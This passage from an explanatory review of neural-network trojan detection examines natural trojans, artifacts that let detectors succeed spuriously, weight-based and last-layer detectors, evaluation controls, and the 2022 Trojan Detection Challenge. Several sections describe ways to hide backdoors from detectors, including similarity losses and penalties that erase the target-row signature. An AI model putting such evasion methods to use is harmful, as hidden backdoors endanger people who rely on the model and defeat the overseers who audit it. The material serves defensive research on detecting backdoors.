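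#### Measuring weaknesses in satellite images

A third study tried to measure natural vulnerabilities without searching for patches. The researchers fine-tuned a network on satellite images of about 60 kinds of site and compared its error rates on one class under two conditions, such as two times of day. Their score was

$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in groups of $n$ and $n'$ images, and $p^*$ is the error rate for both groups together. For military sites, the score was −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8:00 and 9:00 with all the others. It was −15.5 for a band of longitudes from 30° to 60° east.

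Scores this far from zero are very unlikely to be chance, but they do not measure how useful a weakness would be to an attacker. If two groups of images have error rates of 40% and 30%, the score is 1.5 with 100 images in each group and 14.8 with 10,000 in each, although the network is no easier to fool. An attacker also cannot move a base to another longitude to exploit a difference in error rates. These results are closer to ordinary misclassification that varies with conditions than to a trigger. The researchers suggest checking whether models with higher scores cause more false alarms, which would be the useful test, but leave it for future work.

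#### Language models

For language models, Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as harmful behaviours that arise from patterns or biases in untampered training data. For example, a model might learn to give abusive answers to questions phrased in a certain way. Their experiments used only clean models and deliberately trojaned ones, so they did not measure natural trojans.

The experiments concerned attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier word. One compared a clean version of Google's Gemma-2 with two trojaned versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". On five prompts for each trigger, the version trained to respond to a word attended to it more than the other two versions did. This comparison might help someone investigate a suspected natural trojan, but it requires a known trigger word, and nobody would know which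 word to examine for a natural trojan. Reese and colleagues' claim that natural trojans are generally harder to detect than planted ones is plausible, but these experiments don't test it.

### Is a natural trojan a false alarm?

Suppose a detector examines the network that learned from the city's yellow stickers, reconstructs a yellow square and reports a trojan. The report is wrong if the buyer wanted to know whether someone had sabotaged the network, but right if the buyer wanted to know whether someone could make the network misread a stop sign.

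TrojAI set out to find sabotage, and Reese and colleagues treat natural trojans as a source of false alarms. There are good reasons for this. Reporting sabotage means accusing a supplier, and a careless supplier calls for a different remedy than a hostile one. The patch experiments also suggest that natural weaknesses are usually less reliable. Yet Reese and colleagues write in their summary that attackers could exploit natural trojans "just like the deliberately planned triggers". If a car ignores a stop sign, the driver is in danger whether the weakness was planted or natural.

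A model-level detector also cannot always determine intent. An attacker could have put the yellow stickers on the signs before the city photographed them. The training set would then be the same as in the innocent case, and every weight in the finished network could be the same too. No examination of the two networks could then tell them apart, even though one would count as trojaned and the other as clean.

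The choice of question changes the label in two of four cases:

| How the model came about | Label if the question is sabotage | Label if the question is exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Planted trojan that works reliably | trojaned | trojaned |
| Planted trojan that hardly ever works | trojaned | clean |
| Honest training that left a reliable trigger | clean | trojaned |
| Honest training with no reliable trigger | clean | clean |

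An evaluator testing for sabotage should label models as clean or trojaned from their training records. Failed and weak trojans then need a separate rule, because the attacker still tampered with the model. Models with natural trojans belong in the clean set, and removing them would make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is.

If labels depend on exploitability, the evaluator has to test every model, including those that nobody tampered with. The evaluator must choose which triggers to search for, how large they may be and how often they must work. Allowing patches that cover 75% of a sign would put many of the untampered networks in the trojaned group. The search method would also affect how detectors rank. If the evaluator finds natural trojans by trigger inversion, detectors based on trigger inversion will tend to agree with the labels, and any detector that catches a weakness the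 search missed will be marked wrong.

The choice of label can noticeably change a detector's score. A detector that flagged exactly the 36 commonly misjudged models among the 252 clean ones of March 2021 would have a false-alarm rate of 14% if the labels came from training records. If a search found a working trigger in all 36, the rate under exploitability labels would be zero. An evaluator who stores both the training history and the measured success of any trigger can calculate the score either way.

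## Can a detector score well by recognising how the models were made?

A detector can in principle score well by recognising how the models were made, as the learning-rate example in the first section showed. It is much harder to tell whether published detectors score well because of pipeline artifacts. Several learn from network weights and reach AUCs close to 1, but most published tests could have given the same results whether the detector had found the backdoor or a by-product of inserting it.

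### Ways the two groups can differ

The table lists the main ways a pipeline artifact can get into a population. "Documented" means that someone has published models or a recipe containing the artifact, whether or not a detector has used it.

| Route | What sets the trojaned models apart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal clean accuracy | more errors on ordinary inputs | documented |
| Extra training data | more examples, and so more weight updates | documented |
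| Uneven classes | more examples of the target class | documented |
| Different learning rate or batch size | larger, smaller or noisier weight changes | documented in an attack demonstration, possible in a reference population |
| Different random seeds | other starting weights | only possible |
| Different source model | weights close to a different original | only possible |
| Selective rejection | a cut-off that the clean models never faced | documented |
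| Different files or number precision | another file layout, or coarser weights | only possible |

The easiest difference to overlook is the amount of training data. In the traffic-sign example from the first section, 861 stamped copies enlarge the training set from 8,612 images to 9,473. With batches of 32 and ten passes through the data, the clean network gets 2,700 weight updates and the trojaned one gets 2,970. Weights generally move further from their starting values the longer training lasts, so a detector that examines weights might respond to the extra 270 updates even if the copies had no trigger on them. All the copies also carry the target label, which may bias the network towards that class.

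A seed is the number that determines a program's random draws, including a network's starting weights. If an evaluator reused a few seeds for the clean networks but drew a new one for each trojaned network, many clean networks would share starting weights, and a classifier could learn to recognise those networks. The two groups would be even easier to tell apart if the clean networks were fine-tuned from one release of a public model and the trojaned networks from another. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so nearly every weight could help identify which release a network came from.

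A detector could separate clean from trojaned networks perfectly by number precision alone. Suppose an evaluator stores the clean networks as 32-bit numbers, but a tool converts the trojaned ones to 16 bits and back. Every weight of ordinary size in the trojaned networks then ends in 13 zero bits, which happens by chance in only one 32-bit weight in 8,192. Reese and colleagues give a related warning that two forms of compression, pruning (removing weights) and quantization (storing them with fewer bits), can change a network's weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or hide one.

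Some detectors deliberately check the model files. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) includes a "quality assurance" step that uses prior knowledge of model files and architecture graphs to find deviations from reference models. This is sensible for a buyer, since a strange file deserves a closer look. But on a reference population, a detector could use the same step to score well by recognising how the evaluator saved the models.

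### How far accuracy alone can get

Here is an invented example. An evaluator trains a large number of digit classifiers. The clean ones have an average accuracy of 98.6% and the trojaned ones 97.4%, and the standard deviation is 0.9 points in both groups. A "detector" measures each network's accuracy on ordinary images and treats lower accuracy as more suspicious. If accuracy follows a bell curve in each group,

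$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{98.6-97.4}{\sqrt{0.9^2+0.9^2}}\right)=\Phi(0.94)\approx 0.83$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Flagging every network under 98.0% would catch 75% of the trojaned models and raise a false alarm on 25% of the clean ones.

A buyer with only 200 test images can measure each network's accuracy only roughly, so the detector's AUC drops slightly, to about 0.74.

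For *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), Sikka, Sur and colleagues used TrojAI's software to make Triggered MNIST, a set of 405 clean and 405 trojaned digit classifiers. The two groups have almost the same average accuracy on clean images, 98.59 ± 0.94% for the clean networks and 97.41 ± 6.50% for the trojaned ones.

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the trojaned networks' accuracies cannot follow a bell curve with a spread of 6.50 points. Most must be close to the average or above it, and a few must be far below. The two invented distributions in this table both match the published average and standard deviation, but they give quite different AUCs.

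| Trojaned networks that fail on clean images | Their accuracy | Average of the other trojaned networks | AUC from accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 405 | 23% | 98.0% | 0.68 |
| 11 of 405 | 59% | 98.5% | 0.54 |

In the second case, accuracy distinguishes the 11 failures but gives almost no information about the other 394 trojaned networks. The averages alone don't show which case is closer to the truth, but anyone with the models could check quickly.

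The rejection rule may explain the failures. Sikka and colleagues discarded trojaned networks with less than 90% accuracy on triggered images, counting the attacker's target label as correct. A network that gave the target label for every image would score 100% on this test, but only about 10% on clean digits. The rule also applied only to trojaned networks, whose architectures were chosen at random, so it could have left the trojaned and clean groups with different mixes of architecture.

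Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, built an earlier set of 900 digit classifiers with the same software and kept some of these factors under control. Each of the three architectures has 100 clean and 200 trojaned networks, and every training set has 60,000 images. Accuracy still differs:

| Architecture | Clean networks | Trojaned networks, by attack and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.1% | 98.8–99.0% |
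| ModdedBadNet | 98.8% | 96.5–97.6% |
| ModdedLeNet5 | 98.7% | 97.3–98.0% |

The trojaned average is lower in all 12 comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.3 points. The gap for BadNet is probably too small to help a detector much. For ModdedBadNet it could be as useful as in the invented example, depending on the spread, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

A detector may use a network's accuracy indirectly. Sikka and colleagues look for neurons that push a network towards a wrong class on clean images. They force these neurons to fire strongly, a few at a time, and record how quickly accuracy falls. In a trojaned network it should fall sharply, because a few neurons encode the trigger. A classifier then judges the network from the resulting accuracy curves. If a curve starts before any neuron is forced to fire, its first point is the network's ordinary accuracy.

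This detector reached an AUC of 0.95 on Triggered MNIST, well above the AUC that accuracy gives in either row of the first table. So accuracy on its own probably doesn't explain the result, although it could have helped.

### What simple weight statistics pick up

Accuracy is at least easy to measure. With weight analysis, it is often unclear what the detector has learned.

Among the summary numbers that the International Computer Science Institute's method uses is the stable rank of a weight matrix $A$,

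$$\frac{\|A\|_F^2}{\|A\|_2^2}=\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+\cdots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies inputs in different directions. A matrix with singular values 2, 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 3. If the first value rises to 6, the stable rank falls to 1.2. A trojan could cause such a change by making a layer respond strongly to one pattern. So could an unusual learning rate, or a class that is simply easy to recognise.

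Huster and colleagues tested a popular explanation of why such statistics work, which is that a trojaned network should have larger weights overall because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. They measured the size of the weights in ResNets from the September 2022 image round, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). The average norms of clean and trojaned networks overlapped too much to tell the two apart.

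Yet when Huster and colleagues gave a random forest the norm of each weight tensor separately, it classified 64% of held-out networks correctly. They conclude that the norms contain information about poisoning, but that there is no strong justification for why they should. Without one, it is hard to say whether trojaned networks from another source would differ from clean ones in the same way.

### Classifying networks by their individual weights

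Huster and colleagues' main method uses individual weights. It treats a network as one long list $T$ of weights and estimates the probability that it is trojaned as

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(W\cdot T+b)}}$$

The classifier learns the number $b$ and the list $W$, which determines how much each weight counts and in which direction. Networks have too many weights for this to work directly, so the method first picks the 25 tensors that best separate clean from trojaned networks in trial runs. It then takes the 1,000 weights in these tensors whose individual AUCs are furthest from 0.5.

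Selecting the weights that best separate clean from trojaned networks will always find some that appear to work. Suppose a reference population had 50 clean and 50 trojaned networks with 10 million weights each, and all the weights were independent noise. The 1,000th best weight would still have an AUC of about 0.73, or 0.27 if its values tended to be lower in trojaned networks. Testing on separate networks exposes such flukes, but not an artifact that those networks share with the reference population.

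The table compares AUCs for both kinds of weight analysis. The linear classifier normally subtracts the source model's weights before comparing networks, and a variant also sorts the weights in each tensor.

| TrojAI round | Summary statistics | Linear classifier | Linear, no subtraction | Linear, sorted | Best rival to the linear method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
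| 11, images | – | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12, malware | 0.99 | – | – | – | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware | 0.99 | – | – | – | – |
| 18, malware | 0.72 | – | – | – | – |

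These are strong results for methods that never run the network, but their probability estimates can be poor. In round 18, the detector using summary statistics had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 of a detector that always answers "50%". Although it ranked trojaned networks above clean ones more often than not, some of its errors were very confident.

Subtracting the source weights helped in rounds 10, 11 and 15, but made no difference for the reinforcement-learning agents, which had no common source. This pattern would appear whether detectors were recognising the trojan or a difference in how the evaluator fine-tuned the clean and trojaned models, because subtraction leaves everything that fine-tuning changed.

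The linear classifier clearly failed only in round 13, where it did little better than guessing. The training and test models in that round had different distributions and different triggers. Only one competing method, a form of trigger inversion, had an AUC above 0.8. A detector would fail like this if it had learned an artifact of the training models, or if it had learned a real trace of the training triggers and other triggers leave different traces.

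In round 11, the sorted method scored 0.99 on the leaderboard, but in a separate comparison of the round's three architectures, Huster and colleagues report AUCs of only 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81 for the same method. An overall AUC can be higher than the AUC for each architecture if architecture itself helps predict whether a network is trojaned. It seems more likely that the two comparisons used different models, but a count of clean and trojaned networks by architecture would settle the question.

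The second comes from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, whose networks were all trained from scratch, so sorting should matter a great deal:

| Network and task | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vision transformer, German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The unsorted classifier separated the CIFAR-100 networks perfectly, although Huster and colleagues say the method performs poorly on this challenge without sorting. One possible cause is a change across a whole layer, such as slightly smaller weights, because it would be visible at every position whatever the order of the units. Either a backdoor or a longer training run might cause such a change. The difference could also be in the last layer, where the outputs have a fixed order.

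### Does model size help decide?

Reese and colleagues report that, for a fixed dataset and trigger type, a classifier using weight statistics detects trojans less accurately as networks get larger. They suggest that a backdoor can be hidden in many tiny weight changes in a large network but requires larger changes to individual weights in a small one. They caution that larger networks also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more reference models, and that different architectures are not strictly comparable.

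Huster and colleagues found something similar in the round with three language tasks. After they added the released test models to their training data, their nine classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.77 on the holdout set. On question answering, the hardest task, the method did better on the smaller Electra and DistilBERT models than on RoBERTa. They suggest that tampering may be easier to spot in a network with little spare capacity, and that buyers might prefer networks no larger than the task requires.

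This explanation is plausible, but it would apply whether the detector was finding a backdoor or an artifact of how the models were made. A slight difference in training length, for example, would also be harder to find if the models had more weights and the number of reference models stayed the same.

### Training on one trigger and testing on another

A detector that has learned only the trace of one trigger should fail on another. Huster and colleagues tested this on 400 networks that they trained from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, using two architectures and two faint triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. Both triggers worked essentially every time. Average accuracy on clean images was 90% in every group of fully connected networks and 93% in every group of convolutional ones, whether the networks were clean or trojaned.

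One set contained half the clean networks and all the checkerboard networks, and the other contained the remaining clean networks and all the watermark networks. A detector was trained on one set and tested on the other.

| Architecture | Training trigger | Test trigger | AUC unsorted | AUC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | watermark | checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | watermark | checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
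| Fully connected | checkerboard | watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | checkerboard | watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

Zhang and colleagues ran a comparable test on their digit classifiers. Their detector computes a single noise pattern that makes a network misread most images, then judges the network from the pattern and its strength. Changing the trigger between training and testing barely mattered:

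| Training trigger | Test trigger | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Type I | Type I | 93.3% |
| Type II | Type II | 91.7% |
| Type I | Type II | 90.0% |
| Type II | Type I | 91.7% |

Each test used 60 networks, so a difference of 1.7 points corresponds to about one network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on the type of trigger.

That conclusion is reasonable within limits, and it rules out simple memorisation. But in each experiment, a single team used the same pipeline to insert both triggers. Any trace of the pipeline would therefore appear in models with either trigger, as with the extra training data in jumbo learning.

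The equal accuracies are somewhat reassuring, but Huster and colleagues report them to the nearest percentage point, which can hide a gap. If trojaned networks were half a point less accurate than clean ones and the standard deviation within each group were 0.3 points, a detector using only accuracy would have an AUC of 0.88.

The task was also easy. With sorting, 20 training networks were enough for an AUC above 0.95, while the method generally needs about 50. A sorted tensor mostly describes how widely its weights spread, so the spread must have differed quite strongly between the clean and trojaned networks. Faint triggers could cause this if they are hard to learn, but so could any consistent difference in how the two groups were trained.

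### The case for a real signature

The best evidence that backdoors leave their own traces comes from the last layer, where there is a reason to expect a particular change. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021), Fields, Samragh and colleagues in San Diego explained why they expected this change and tested for it.

An image classifier usually turns an image into a list of features $z$, none of them negative. Its last layer has one row of weights $W_i$ for each class and calculates the class's score as $W_i\cdot z$. When the network trains on an image, each row changes by

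$$\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the label is $i$ and 0 otherwise. The change is positive for the labelled class and negative for all the others. An ordinary row therefore grows only when the network trains on images of its own class.

A trigger that works on every class changes this for the target row. Suppose a stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit" and its features are 2, 0, 1 and 1. If the network gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a training step on this image adds 0.18, 0, 0.09 and 0.09 to the "speed limit" row. Warning signs with the trigger increase other weights in the same row. Since much of the original sign is still visible, the row accumulates weight on features from every class, and its average weight should be unusually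 high.

To look for this, Fields and colleagues calculate the average weight of each row and then a gap statistic called Dixon's Q:

$$Q=\frac{\text{largest average}-\text{second largest}}{\text{largest average}-\text{smallest}}$$

For averages of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.06, $Q$ is 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63. If the last average were 0.02, $Q$ would be 0.25. With eight classes, a $Q$ above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. This threshold comes from a standard statistical table, so the method can work without reference models.

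The detector was tested on 174 trojaned and 502 clean networks from TrojAI's second image round. With polygon triggers and a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the trojaned networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Trojans triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a 2% miss rate for these at a 9% false-alarm rate, but its table gives a 16.3% miss rate at the same false-alarm rate, so the 2% figure may be a mistake. The thresholds also appear to have been chosen on the same networks, which would make the results look slightly better than they should.

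This evidence is stronger than a high AUC from a trained classifier because it points to a specific class. There is no obvious reason why a different file format or a few extra passes through the data would raise the average of one row, let alone the row for the attacker's target. Fields and colleagues plotted four classifiers of German traffic signs, two clean and two trojaned, that they had trained identically except for the target class. The target was a clear outlier among the 43 classes in both trojaned networks, while the clean networks had no notable outliers.

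One artifact in the catalogue is that many attacks add examples to the target class, which might raise that class's row even without a trojan. German traffic signs are a good test of this because the class sizes are already very uneven, with 210 training images in class 0 and 2,250 in class 3. The target row stood out whether the attacker chose class 0 or class 3, and class 3's row did not stand out in the clean networks despite its extra images.

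The strength of the signal also depends on the attack. Among the TrojAI networks, $Q$ tended to rise with the share of poisoned data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters. Sikka and colleagues saw a clearer pattern on the same round with their own detector, whose AUC was 0.55 for trojans that attacked one class, 0.63 for two classes and 0.95 for all classes. A fixed artifact, such as a file format that all trojaned networks share, would be equally easy to detect in all three groups, but an artifact that grows with the attack, such as a loss of accuracy, could produce the same trend.

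### How far the signature reaches

A raised row does not always stand out. Fields and colleagues examined a trojaned age classifier in which the target row had increased as predicted and the others had decreased. But the target's average had started unusually low, so it still wasn't an outlier. The detector might also flag a clean network if one of its classes were a catch-all for very different images, since that class's row would draw on many kinds of features.

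An attacker who knows the method can hide the signature. Fields and colleagues trained ten networks with a penalty on the gap between the target row and the rest. The target row no longer stood out, but clean accuracy fell from 97.6 ± 0.3% to 95.8 ± 0.5%, and the trigger's success rate fell from 99.1% to 98.3%. They suggest that the lower accuracy could reveal tampering when a buyer knows what accuracy to expect. In these experiments, accuracy would separate networks trained with and without the penalty almost perfectly. That would help against this attacker, but the detector would again be relying on accuracy and would raise false alarms on clean networks that were poorly trained. The penalty also left another trace in the target row, where a large group of weights had all shifted to the same small negative value.

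The argument also applies only to trojans that send every kind of triggered input to one output. A trojan that attacks a single class or gives each class its own wrong label doesn't do this. The trojans in the LavaWorld agents don't either, because an agent on its way into the lava still has to choose different moves at different steps. The last-layer signature therefore can't explain the linear classifier's AUC of 1.00 on those agents.

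## Which controls separate the backdoor from the way the models were made?

The last-layer signature has an explanation that ties it to the backdoor, but most detectors' results do not. For those, the evidence that a detector responds to the backdoor has to come from how the evaluator builds the population. If the clean and trojaned networks differed only in the backdoor, a detector that told them apart would have to be using the backdoor or something it caused. In real populations, the networks also differ in other ways, and each control removes some of these artifacts but has drawbacks.

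### Matched twins

A matched clean twin is a clean network that the evaluator trains exactly like a particular trojaned one, except for the poison. The example sign classifier from earlier trains on 12,000 images, and in 240 of them a class 4 sign carries a polygon and the label 9. Its twin trains on the same images, but those 240 have no polygon and keep the label 4. Both networks start from the same random weights, follow the same learning-rate schedule and go through the images in the same order. Each trains for ten epochs in batches of 32, for a total of 3,750 weight updates.

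Giving each trojaned model a clean twin trained with the same recipe rules out extra data, longer training, different seeds and different source models as explanations for differences between the two. It also controls for changes that the trojan forces on the recipe. If the poisoned training converges only at a lower learning rate, for example, the twin is trained at that rate too. Evaluators can make twins with existing tools, since TrojAI's software produces an unpoisoned training table when the trigger fraction is zero. The four traffic-sign classifiers that Fields and colleagues trained identically except for the target class come close to this design.

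Twins need little extra computation, because half of the population has to be clean anyway. But 1,000 paired networks have only 500 different sets of starting weights. The evaluator also has to keep twins together when splitting the networks into training and test sets. Otherwise, the training network most similar to a test network may be its twin, which has the opposite label, and a classifier that relies on similarity could be systematically wrong.

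Comparing each trojaned network with its clean twin is more sensitive than computing AUC over the whole population. Suppose the things twins share, such as architecture and starting weights, give a detector's score a standard deviation of 1. Each network adds its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a trojan raises the score by 0.4. The trojaned network then scores higher than its twin in 92% of pairs, but the AUC is only 0.61. The trojan clearly affects the score, but a buyer who has one network and no twin could do very little with that effect.

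### Decoy triggers

A trojaned network and its clean twin still differ in two ways. The trojaned one trained on images with polygons, and some of its labels were wrong. The polygons alone might matter, because a network trained on them may develop hidden units that respond to them regardless of the labels.

A decoy trigger is a trigger pattern that has no effect on the label. To control for the polygons used as triggers, the evaluator pastes them onto as many of the clean network's training images as of the trojaned network's, but leaves the clean network's labels correct. Both sets of images then go through the same image-processing code.

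TrojAI used decoys inside trojaned networks to make triggers class-conditional. Decoys became more important in the fourth image round, when triggers could have conditions for the first time, as TrojAI announced in *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020). A network is unlikely to learn to respond only to a red polygon unless it also trains on polygons of other colours with correct labels.

It is less clear whether clean networks also received decoys. NIST's page for the third image round does not mention any, and it lists triggered example images only for poisoned networks. This suggests that the clean networks in the early image rounds were trained without polygons. If so, a detector could have done well by recognising networks trained with them. Practice may have changed in later rounds, and each round's configuration files should show what was done.

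The software bug in the first image round accidentally created a related control by leaving six triggerless networks marked as poisoned. In its notice about the training models, NIST does not say whether their labels had changed, and it tells researchers not to use them. Six networks would be too few for a test anyway, but such models would be worth making on purpose.

However, decoys make clean networks less ordinary. A network that has learned to ignore polygons may be harder to fool with any similar patch, so trigger inversion may find nothing suspicious in it. If every clean network in a test were trained with decoys, the false-alarm rate could be lower than on networks from outside the test. The evaluator therefore also needs some clean networks trained without decoys.

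### Accuracy floors

NIST required accuracy above 99% from every network in the third image round, which limits the gap between clean and trojaned networks to less than one point. But AUC depends on the gap relative to the spread within each group, and a minimum accuracy narrows both. Suppose the clean networks average 99.7% and the trojaned ones 99.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points in each group. Using exact accuracy to tell the groups apart would still give an AUC of 0.83, the same as in the earlier example with a gap of 1.2 points.

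But nobody can measure accuracy that precisely with a few images. On 200 test images, most of these networks make one error or none, and the AUC drops to about 0.61. The third round supplied 10 to 20 example images for each of 5 to 25 classes, so a detector had between 50 and 500 images. A high accuracy floor therefore protects well against detectors that measure accuracy, but less well against weight analysis, which may pick up whatever caused the gap.

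How the networks reach the accuracy floor also matters. If the evaluator trains each network until it passes, trojaned networks that learn more slowly will get more epochs, which replaces a difference in accuracy with a difference in training length. If the evaluator trains them all for a fixed time and discards those that fail, the remaining trojaned networks may have unusually mild trojans. In a population of twins, the evaluator also has to discard the partner of each failed network to keep the pairs matched.

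### Adversarial training for every network

Adversarial training alters some of the images to increase the network's error, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. NIST added it to the third image round, using two methods. Projected gradient descent changes an image in 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. The other method, named after the paper that introduced it, *Fast is better than free*, takes one larger step.

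Both methods limit the change to each pixel to $\varepsilon$, which is 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels out of 255. Projected gradient descent takes $n$ steps of size $2\varepsilon/n$. With a limit of 8 levels and four steps, for example, each step can change a pixel by 4 levels, and the software cuts any total above 8 back to 8. The fast method uses a step of $1.2\varepsilon$. The software attacked either 10% or 30% of the batches. This gives 24 possible settings for projected gradient descent, which also varies the number of steps, and six for the fast method.

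This control is meant to remove adversarial examples that trigger inversion could mistake for planted triggers. It only partly works, because the attacks it defends against make faint changes across the whole image, and resisting them doesn't necessarily help a network resist a bright patch.

A 16-step attack requires about 16 extra passes through the network for each batch, so attacking 30% of the batches makes training take nearly six times as much computation. Attacking the same share with the fast method adds only about 30%.

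Adversarial training, when used as a control, may also cause false alarms. In several TrojAI rounds, the clean networks that many detectors misjudged tended to have stronger adversarial training. An evaluator therefore has to choose the strength of this training independently of whether a network is clean or trojaned.

An attacker might also adversarially train only the trojaned network, to hide it from detectors that look for fragile behaviour. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* presents a detector and reports that it works even on adversarially trained trojaned networks. The detector takes images unlike the training data and alters them to look more familiar to the network. If the network then accepts them as familiar much more often, the detector treats this as a sign of a trojan. Testing the detector properly requires clean networks with the same adversarial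 training, because otherwise it might be recognising the training method instead of the trojan.

### Randomised nuisance features

A nuisance feature is a property of the data that is irrelevant to the task but happens to predict the answer. Network traffic can contain such features. One TrojAI task used classifiers that detect "command and control" packets, which pass between infected computers and the attacker controlling them. Majurski (2024), in *cyber-network-c2-feb2024 is now Live ont he Leaderboard*, opened a round on this task on 10 February 2024. In March, NIST published a training set for the same task, containing ResNets of two sizes trained on the USTC-TFC2016 traffic collection.

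Each packet identifies the sending and receiving computers by IP address, which is used for routing across the internet, and in many recordings also by MAC address, which is used on the local network. If most of the recorded malware ran on one machine, a classifier could learn that machine's address instead of what malicious traffic looks like. Suppose 90% of malicious packets and 2% of harmless ones come from one address. With equal numbers of both kinds, checking the address alone would give 94% accuracy.

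Every network trained on this data could then have a natural trojan, because changing the address would get a malicious packet past it. Trigger inversion might find the address in clean and trojaned networks alike and raise many false alarms. In principle, giving every packet random addresses should remove the correlation and reduce the accuracy of the address check to 50%. NIST's catalogue record for the March training set has no information on how the addresses were handled, so the round is not evidence that the control works.

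Randomising addresses also makes the networks less realistic, because a real traffic classifier might use addresses to recognise known malicious servers, for example. The evaluator must randomise the data for both groups, because doing so only for the trojaned networks would create a new artifactual difference between the groups.

The way the evaluator runs the training jobs can also create differences between the clean and trojaned networks. If all the clean networks train in March and all the trojaned ones in April, a software update in between could leave a trace in every trojaned network. Running the jobs in random order on randomly chosen machines protects against this and against other differences that the evaluator didn't think to control for.

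### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Another approach is to make the trojaned networks resemble clean ones after training. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes an academic competition that did this. Its detection track had 3,000 networks, divided equally into training, validation and test sets. The networks covered four tasks (MNIST, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), so each task had 250 training networks, half of them trojaned. The triggers were split evenly between patches and patterns blended into the whole image. The rules did not allow competitors to train more trojaned networks.

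#### How the organisers hid the trojans

The organisers made the trojaned networks by fine-tuning clean ones instead of training from random weights. They added "similarity losses", which penalise a trojaned network for differing from the distribution of clean ones. They also trained the trojaned networks for specificity, meaning that a network should behave normally when an image has the wrong trigger. They call the results evasive trojans.

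Mazeika and colleagues describe these losses in words and leave the details to a companion paper. One simple way to write an objective with the same ingredients, though not necessarily theirs, is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}+L_{\text{trigger}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{similarity}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{specificity}}$$

In order, the terms penalise errors on ordinary images, failures of the trigger, differences from clean networks and reactions to wrong triggers. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ scale the last two.

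A separate track invited competitors to make better evasive trojans. Each entry was a set of 200 trojaned digit classifiers with an attack success rate above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors on each set and took the highest AUC as its score, so lower was better. One detector was Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier, which the organisers trained on the submitted networks. Another used only the networks' accuracy.

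The remaining detector tested specificity with an entropy measure like the one Harikumar and colleagues used. It put random triggers on images and averaged the network's predictions. If random triggers sent half the images to a single digit, the entropy of the average would fall from 3.32 bits to about 2.42, and the detector would rate the network as more suspicious.

| Digit classifiers | Highest AUC of the three detectors |
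|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 0.941 |
| Organisers' evasive trojans | 0.739 |
| Third-placed entry | 0.542 |
| Second-placed entry | 0.526 |
| Winning entry | 0.493 |

The scores near 0.5 look better than they are. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that their rules rewarded competitors for pushing the accuracy and specificity detectors below 0.5, but reversing the scores of a detector with an AUC of 0.3 gives an AUC of 0.7. Unusually high accuracy can therefore identify a trojaned network as easily as unusually low accuracy. The organisers report that the three best entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after allowing for this, and that the meta-classifier did no better than chance on those entries.

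#### Near-perfect detection

The organisers then held a final round on 1,000 more digit classifiers, half of them trojaned with the recipe from the second-placed entry. Most existing detectors were close to guessing, but the competitors' new ones were almost perfect:

| Detector | AUC in the detection track (four tasks) | AUC in the final round (digits only) |
|---|---|---|
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
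| Third-best entry | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS, which stimulates neurons artificially | 0.629 | 0.490 |

Hiding a trojan from known detectors does not hide it from new ones. Exness, the team that won the detection track, calculated summary statistics for the weights in each layer and trained simple regression models on them. This worked well on every task except traffic signs. A team from Indiana University scored 1.00 in the final round with a more complex classifier that also worked directly on the weights.

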